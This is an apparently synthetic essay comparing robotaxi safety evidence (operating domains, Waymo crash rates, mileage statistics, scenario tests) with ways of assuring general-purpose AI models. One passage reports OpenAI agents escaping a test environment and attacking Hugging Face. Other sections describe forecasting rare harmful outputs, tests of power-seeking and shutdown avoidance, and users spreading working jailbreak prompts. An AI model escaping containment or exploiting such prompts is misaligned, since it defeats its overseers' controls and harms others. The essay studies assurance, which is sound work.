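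A company can restrict a model's dangerous abilities to customers it has vetted, such as firms that test their clients' computer security. As an invented example, suppose that ten million people can use a public model, one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious harm and tries once, and the safeguards fail 5% of the time. The expected number of successes is 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 5. If only 2,000 vetted users have access, with the same share of malicious people and no safeguards, the expected number is 0.02. Restricting access can therefore prevent more harm than improving refusals. The advantage shrinks if attackers work to get approved or steal approved users' accounts.

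**Limits on tools and authorised scope.** For an agent, the company can list the files, network addresses and commands it may use, and ordinary software can check each action against the list. This is the closest counterpart to an ODD, because an address is either on the list or not. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes an operating envelope of this kind for agents that help to manage traffic. It would specify, among other things:

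- the part of the road network and the traffic and weather conditions
- how recent the sensor data must be
- which actions the agent may take
- the versions of the model and its tools
- when a human must supervise
- what resources exist for a fallback
- which cases are excluded

It makes sense to specify the model version in a general-purpose model's domain, although the taxi's ODD does not include one. A new model may be able to use the same permissions in ways the old one could not, so evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

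OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) varies such limits across research, use by employees and release to the public. During research the company knows least about how a model will behave, so it trains frontier models in isolated environments with no live internet access. As a model gains access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage it judges whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The stages resemble a taxi company's opening of one district after another, except that each stage adds access and users rather than listed tasks.

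Permissions limit what an agent can access, but not what a person does with its output. An agent can also use a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose, such as sending a fraudulent email. The limits themselves can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since said that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

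The EU AI Act comes nearest to Khlaaf's approach. It names high-risk uses in particular domains and sets obligations according to a system's intended purpose and context of use, as Kempermann and colleagues describe. A company that sells a model for deciding which patients to treat first has stated a medical purpose, and regulators can judge the model against it. If the company sells a general assistant instead, it has stated no such purpose, even if thousands of users ask the assistant medical questions every day. Intended purpose therefore limits what companies may sell without meeting the relevant obligations, but has much less effect on what users do.

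The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional obligations for those that pose "systemic risk". These apply to the model before anyone has chosen an application. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the company's public summary of how it assesses such risks under the EU's Code of Practice. The law uses a domain if a seller has declared one, and otherwise requires the developer to examine what the model can do.

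### Capability thresholds as an alternative

An ODD fixes the conditions in which a system is used. A developer that uses capability thresholds instead assesses what a model could do under any conditions, for anyone who might use it.

The logic is easiest to see with a formula like the one for taxis. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of use that fall in different contexts, and r₁, r₂ and so on the rates of some particular harm in each. The overall rate is:

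R = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + …

Nobody can list all the contexts in which a general-purpose model will be used, or know their shares beforehand. But if the model is unable to cause the harm, r is zero in every context and the shares do not matter. A developer that could show this would have an argument that covers all uses, which no ODD can provide.

OpenAI's framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets tiers of capability for three of them. For manipulation it considers monitoring after release more suitable than evaluations beforehand. The tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons are, in shortened form:

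| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background in creating a known threat |
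| 3 | With tools, working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from a high-level goal, without human intervention | Help that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the full engineering cycle without human intervention |

To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first works out how someone might use it to cause severe harm. It then runs evaluations that measure the dangerous ability indirectly, since it cannot have people build a weapon to test whether the model helps. It also gathers evidence from expert red teaming and outside evaluators. OpenAI makes the final decision by judging all the evidence together, and if it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It releases the model only if it considers the risk that remains after safeguards acceptable.

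Such evaluations are much better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a novice build a weapon. Even a failed test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because better tools or prompts might bring out an ability that the testers missed. OpenAI therefore treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

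The argument from inability is also beginning to fail for the strongest models. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer assume that every r is zero for cyberattacks. It has to rely on safeguards, and the remaining risk again depends on context, that is, on who gets access and what they try.

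The thresholds are changing. Astra was designated under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an older document that overlaps with the *Frontier Governance Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman were proposing capability limits for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit. The proposal left open how anyone would enforce this.

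Altman and Brockman want to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is even further from a context of use than the tiers, since it does not refer to any harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that they do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. A shared limit needs a measurement that everyone can repeat, which perplexity does not currently provide.

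### Is a capability a hazard?

Safety engineers such as McDermid and colleagues object more fundamentally that a capability is not in itself a hazard. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that capability evaluations are displacing established safety assessment in military uses, their main concern. A model's score on general tasks does not show a commander whether it will identify targets reliably, and a developer that calls such evaluations "safety" may lead buyers to think that somebody has checked this.

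They also object to who sets the thresholds. In the tradition they defend, elected representatives, regulators and experts decide how much risk a society will accept, and engineers then show that a system stays below that level. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also includes figures, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But these figures describe how severe an event would be, while Starr's is a rate. The tiers don't state how likely such an event may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. This part of the objection holds even if capabilities are the right thing to measure.

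Developers can reply that misuse scenarios have their own context. OpenAI's tier 2 for biology specifies an actor (a novice with a basic technical background), an outcome (a known threat) and a baseline (the tools available in 2021). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer, which prepares its models for testing with the tools that "a particular threat actor might seek to leverage". These details cover most of the elements of a hazard analysis. Which product the attacker used to reach the model hardly matters, because a released pathogen is just as harmful whether the instructions came from a chat window or a pharmacy's AI assistant.

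McDermid and colleagues partly concede this. They suggest treating dangerous capabilities as what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", meaning failures with unusually far-reaching consequences, such as an engine bursting and throwing fragments through power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They still think developers need systematic methods to work out what such a failure could lead to. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, but they don't accept that it turns capabilities into hazards.

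The reply is convincing for a small number of catastrophic misuses, where a developer can describe the attacker and the outcome fairly precisely and the harm would be severe almost anywhere. It is weaker for loss of control, where there may be no attacker to describe and where OpenAI calls most of its tiers exploratory. It doesn't help the woman with kidney disease, because none of OpenAI's four categories covers ordinary medication advice. If wrong doses killed 60 people in a year, one at a time, no single incident would come near 50 deaths. For medication advice, the company would still need an assessment like Khlaaf's, along with the estimate of likelihood that hers leaves out.

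## Evidence from use: miles driven and model interactions

The most direct way to estimate the likelihood of a harm is to let people use the system and count what goes wrong. That count must be divided by exposure, the amount of use over which the failures occurred. Robotaxi companies measure exposure in miles, while a chat company might count conversations and a company selling an agent might count tasks. The resulting rate depends on the mix of conditions, as a robotaxi's crash rate does inside its ODD.

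### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a taxi has the same small probability p of a certain failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). To claim with confidence c that the true rate is below p, the company must drive so far that a fleet with rate p would have failed at least once with probability c:

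1 − e^(−pn) ≥ c, so n ≥ −ln(1 − c) / p

Driving n miles without a failure supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n per mile, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The numerator is about 0.7 at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 4.6 at 99%.

The 95% confidence level means that a fleet with a rate of exactly p would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. The level is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the fleet's rate is below p.

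Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it would rise to about 578 million.

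Claiming that its cars are no worse than human drivers is usually not enough for a company. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to measure a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and the mileage needed to show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate. All their figures below are for 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
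|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is much larger than in the first because the company has to observe failures to measure their rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, so the fleet would have to kill about 96 people. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Accepting a 50% chance would cut the requirement from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the requirement would be 215 billion miles.

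Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo added about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take about 54 years, rather than the 500 Kalra and Paddock estimated. But fleets now drive more than enough miles to measure injury and crash rates.

The calculation also depends on the conditions in which the miles are driven. When engineers discussed Kalra and Paddock's results on a mailing list, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the miles count only if the driverless cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

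### Very high reliability and prior evidence

Two 1993 papers describe the limits of this approach for software that must almost never fail. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy and 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

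Butler and Finelli considered whether redundancy could avoid this problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each program to a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours is practical. But experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make related mistakes, and confirming that the two programs fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the combined failure rate directly.

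Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to show that if an assessor starts with practically no information about a system and sees it run for a time t without failure, the probability that it will run for another t without failure is only about one half. For example, after ten years without failure, the assessor could give the system only about an even chance of running for another ten without one.

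Cars face an easier safety target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 per ten million hours, nearly 300 times the aircraft figure. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that meeting the strictest targets requires both testing and a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning.

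Assessors do start with some information about a taxi, however, because its developer has simulated it, analysed its design and watched earlier versions drive. Littlewood, Strigini, Bloomfield and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets assessors use such evidence without overstating what they know. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states a single belief, such as being 90% sure that the rate is no higher than some low value ε, and then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits that belief.

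Call the strength of the belief θ, and let the target rate p be higher than ε. The least favourable distribution puts all of the θ at exactly ε and all of the remaining doubt just above p. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it is no higher than the human rate. The formula with no prior belief requires 275 million. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 300 million, slightly more than that formula requires. Prior evidence can replace a great deal of driving, but only if it justifies strong confidence before the fleet starts driving. That confidence has to come mainly from tests and design analysis.

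### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of these in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police reports and estimates of miles driven in the areas it serves. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates differ between districts. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. It does not make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

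The table gives Waymo's counts, which include every crash regardless of fault. The intervals are calculated from those counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. This calculation treats the human figures as exact, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
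| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, at an intersection between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

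The smallest reduction is for front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another vehicle hits the taxi from behind. According to Smart Cities Dive, an independent study described below found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Waymo's current figures extend a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Its results were similar. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

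The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, did its own count of crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed duplicate records and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. A Poisson interval for that count gives a reduction of about 60% to 76%. There were 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

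Results for individual cities are less uniform. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered little driving. Waymo, however, reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two studies count different things, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. Even so, Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, while its own cars' injury crash rates in the two cities are similar. The size of the San Francisco reduction therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of that benchmark.

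### What remains unproven about deaths

Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on deaths separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* reports that its cars had been in two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone inside the Waymo. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the national human rate of 1.09 deaths is well inside that range. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

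Fault matters more when there are so few crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. Counting this crash against Waymo is consistent with the human figures, which also ignore fault. But Waymo has had only two fatal crashes, too few to expect such cases to average out.

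The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, since similar collisions produce both. The death count itself does not establish this, and the inference could be wrong if driverless cars have some rare type of crash that is unusually likely to kill.

### Objections to the mileage figures

Some critics object that Waymo has driven very little compared with the roughly three trillion miles people in the United States drive each year. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) treats this as a limit on direct comparison. Waymo replies, correctly, that statistical certainty depends on the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. A gap between 182 injury crashes and an expected 1,023 would be no more convincing if people drove less. But the small share of national driving does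 limit where the result applies. For example, Waymo's cities had no significant snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison does not cover the closed construction zones that led to the freeway restriction.

Waymo compares its cars with current traffic, which includes people driving old cars and people looking at their phones. Infobae cites critics who argue that beating this group mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which new cars driven by people also have. Waymo says it chose this comparison because it wants to know how its cars affect road safety today. It also says the insurer Swiss Re has worked with it on a comparison with people driving the newest cars, using insurance claims.

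A dispute in New York shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, and reported that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. City Journal, in an opinion piece defending robotaxis, replied that Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles, against 16 in 1.75 billion for the New York fleet. The intervals for the two rates overlap (0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the fleet), and the two organizations conceded in their report that the rates might be comparable. Waymo's rate for all injury crashes was 0.71 per million miles, compared with 2.15 for the New York fleet.

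The New York fleet's rate of deaths and serious injuries is about 0.009 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its own cities is 0.21, which is 23 times as high. New York's lower speeds could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain most of it, because the two human rates for injuries of any kind differ by less than a factor of two. The two sources probably define or record serious injuries differently, which makes the 95% reduction in serious injuries less certain than its interval suggests. The 82% reduction in all injuries is more reliable. It would still be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes.

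In California, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This lowers Waymo's injury count because an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, but it does not explain the reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

The formula for a clean record assumes a constant p, but Waymo keeps changing its software. On a strict view, each update restarts the count, so no company could accumulate 275 million miles on a single version.

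Comparing successive reports gives some evidence of whether newer software is as safe as the old. Waymo's figures to the end of March 2026 imply about 156 injury crashes, and comparing them with the later report implies about 26 more in the following three months, or 0.5 per million miles compared with 0.7 before. The newer software does not seem to be worse. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the old version's record can also justify some prior confidence in the new one if engineers have good reason to think that the change did no harm.

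Neither answer covers rare failures. Waymo's fleet drives nearly four million miles a week, so at 0.5 injury crashes per million miles it should have about two a week. An update that multiplied that rate by ten would soon be obvious. But at its average rate, the fleet has only about two serious crashes a year, and an update that doubled that number could go unnoticed for years while running in every car.

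**Company data.** Waymo calculated most of these results itself. It takes its crash data from reports that federal rules require, and publishes the report identifiers so that others can repeat the work. IIHS reached similar conclusions with different methods. But nobody outside the company can check the mileage in the same way, because companies do not have to report it. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily but its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS president David Harkey said that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

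Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Streetsblog USA notes that crash counts leave out robotaxis that pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or park in cycle lanes. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without being in a collision. Incident reports are needed to find such cases, because better collision statistics would not reveal them.

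### A careful and competent driver

Comparing driverless taxis with average drivers shows whether they improve on current traffic. Britain has chosen a stricter standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, and a draft went out for consultation on 17 June 2026. According to National Law Review, the draft's two main aims are that authorised vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads be safer with them than without them.

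Ten principles make this more specific. Among other things, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, interact safely with emergency services and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. They should not disproportionately increase the risk to any one group of road users, so a fleet could not offset extra deaths among cyclists with fewer among motorists. When developers compare their vehicles with human drivers, they should use data from similar places and circumstances that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the rules.

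No country records how many miles unimpaired drivers travel. A police report may show that a driver was drunk, but nobody knows what share of all miles drunk drivers account for, so the crash rate per mile for other drivers can't be calculated reliably. Waymo gives this as its reason for not using unimpaired drivers as a benchmark. In earlier work, it compared its system's collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the conflict ahead.

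The size of the difference is therefore uncertain. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of its human benchmark, so careful and competent drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match it. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These categories overlap and the figures cover only fatal crashes, so they don't establish how many fewer injury crashes careful drivers have. But if careful drivers had half as many as average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

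Human performance also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a fixed benchmark would gradually become too easy.

The right yardstick for a general-purpose model is much less clear. For the woman asking about ibuprofen, it might be a careful and competent pharmacist, and for an agent that handles customer records, a competent employee with the same permissions. A request for a poem may not need one. Comparing the model with what people do now would give different answers, because the woman's realistic alternative may be a search engine or a guess. A model could be much safer than a guess and still much worse than a pharmacist. The company would have to choose a yardstick for each use, and then somebody would have to measure how often the humans fail, because pharmacies don't publish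 anything comparable to a crash rate per million miles for questions asked at the counter.

Even a good standard for judging a single answer would not account for how many more people a model's error can reach. A pharmacist who is wrong about a drug misinforms the customers of one shop, while a model that makes the same error may repeat it to everyone who asks.

### From miles to conversations

Suppose the chat company draws a million conversations at random from its traffic, checks all of them for one type of serious failure and finds none. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then three per million. If the product handles one billion conversations a day (an invented figure), that bound still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day.

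To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need three billion clean conversations. Its model handles that many conversations in three days. Waymo needed years to collect its miles, whereas a popular model accumulates conversations faster than anyone can examine them. At one minute each, a reader would need about 5,700 years without a break to get through three billion.

The company must therefore use software to look for failures, and the software will miss some. If it detects 60% of them, the million clean conversations only show that the failure rate is below five per million, or 5,000 a day. The company has to estimate that detection rate from known failures, which may not resemble undiscovered ones. A taxi company can detect failures more easily because a crash dents the car and usually leads to a report, while an answer with a wrong dose looks like any other answer.

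Counting works for failures that are common enough and that graders can recognise. If the model leaves out the kidney warning in 2% of its answers about ibuprofen doses, a sample of 10,000 such answers will contain about 200 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 14% of its true value. The company can then change the model and count again, as IIHS or Waymo can for minor crashes.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not yet shown

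Before release, a model has no user traffic, and a test set may hold only hundreds or thousands of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from such a set than that it produced no failures. A model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The paper calls the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer would want to know whether a prompt that led to a refusal has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

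Most of the danger lies in the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the value that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes such as the worst flood in a century. If that holds, the score of the one-in-n prompt rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

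An invented example shows the effect. On this line, −ln Q(n) falls by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold, here by half.

| One prompt in | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the thousand prompts once would probably have seen only refusals. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt is forecast to succeed more than a third of the time.

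Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts per substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all of the scores instead of the highest ones, did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more serious error because they give developers false reassurance.

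The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some must have missed by far more. For efficiency, most of these tests measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

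Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary use by businesses. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

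The method also forecasts the total risk from many prompts that are each unlikely to succeed. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of a billion prompts independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. With enough prompts, a product can be almost certain to fail at least once even if no single prompt makes it fail regularly.

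Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They consider this a small extension of the forecast line, which it is on a logarithmic plot. But they also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reveal the true shape of the tail, and a line through ten points would not show a bend further out.

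The forecasts also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in use. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They could, for example, simulate a deployment by having the new model write the next reply in users' past conversations with the previous one. This would include odd requests that no tester would have invented, but it could not show what people will ask once they learn that the new model can do more. Simulating deployment is harder for an agent, because the recorded files and web pages no longer fit the agent's actions once the new model takes a different step from the previous one. A model that recognises the simulation as a test might also behave differently.

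### When users look for failures

Some users deliberately search for a model's weaknesses, whereas the taxi encounters hazards such as rain by chance. Suppose that one in ten million ordinary conversations gets past a safeguard. A random sample of a million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such case, but a billion conversations a day produce about 100. If somebody then finds a wording that reliably works and posts it online, and 50,000 people try it the next day, the daily number of failures rises from about 100 to about 50,100, although the model has not changed.

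The failure rate in this example depends on what users know and want, so it is not a stable property of the model. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to people who do not adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Testers can instead optimise prompts to find failures directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that this may produce prompts that users are unlikely ever to write, or miss real weaknesses by searching in the wrong place.

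Repetition also breaks the assumption that failures are independent. A taxi driver cannot reproduce a near miss on demand, but an attacker who gets one useful answer from a model can save the prompt and reuse it, with small changes, until the company blocks it. For some harms, the attacker doesn't even need to reuse the prompt, because one complete set of instructions is enough and can be copied freely. The risk of these harms depends on whether anyone ever succeeds, which an average over all conversations hardly reflects.

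Many harms are never counted. The woman with kidney disease may fall ill weeks after the conversation and not connect the two. Someone who used a model to plan a fraud has good reason not to report it. The company sees the text but not its consequences, so at best it can count answers that might have caused harm.

For a single catastrophe, the natural unit of exposure is time, and there is very little of it. One year without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per year at 95% confidence, and ten such years would only lower it to about one every three years. These bounds also assume a constant risk, but developers release more capable models several times a year and the number of users keeps changing.

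## Evidence from tests: driving scenarios and model evaluations

Developers can collect evidence from use only after the public is exposed to the system, and evidence about rare failures accumulates slowly. In a test, the developer chooses the situation. A taxi company can stage a car swerving in front of one of its taxis on a wet road, either on a track or thousands of times in a simulator, instead of waiting for it to happen. A model's developer can have testers, or other models, make dangerous requests. In both cases, the hard part is using the test results to support a claim about the situations that will arise in use.

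### From a description to a pass criterion

Vehicle developers build scenario libraries from three main sources. Crash records contain situations that human drivers failed to handle, but few near misses. Recorded driving shows how often ordinary events happen but contains few emergencies. Experts add situations that could happen but appear in neither source.

PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, made it common to describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) also uses these levels.

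The functional scenario for a cut-in, for example, might read, "On a city street, a slower car moves from the next lane into the taxi's lane, just ahead of it." The values below are invented.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 20–50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Other car's speed | 10–50 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap as the other car enters the lane | 3–40 m | 10 m |
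| Surface | Dry or wet asphalt | Wet asphalt |

The taxi is closing at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. If the other car holds its speed, the gap needed to avoid a collision is:

gap = Δv × t + Δv² / (2a)

Here Δv is the closing speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. A taxi that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.78 + 2.57 = 5.35 m, so it avoids this collision with 4.65 m to spare.

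A pass criterion of "no collisions" would be too strict, since some cut-ins leave nobody enough room. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a model of a competent human driver to decide which cut-ins a system should be able to avoid. Suppose the benchmark driver brakes as hard as the taxi but takes 1.2 seconds to react, and so needs 9.24 m of room. The taxi passes if it avoids every collision that this driver would avoid.

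| Gap | Taxi | Benchmark driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Avoids the car, 4.65 m left | Avoids it, 0.76 m left | Pass |
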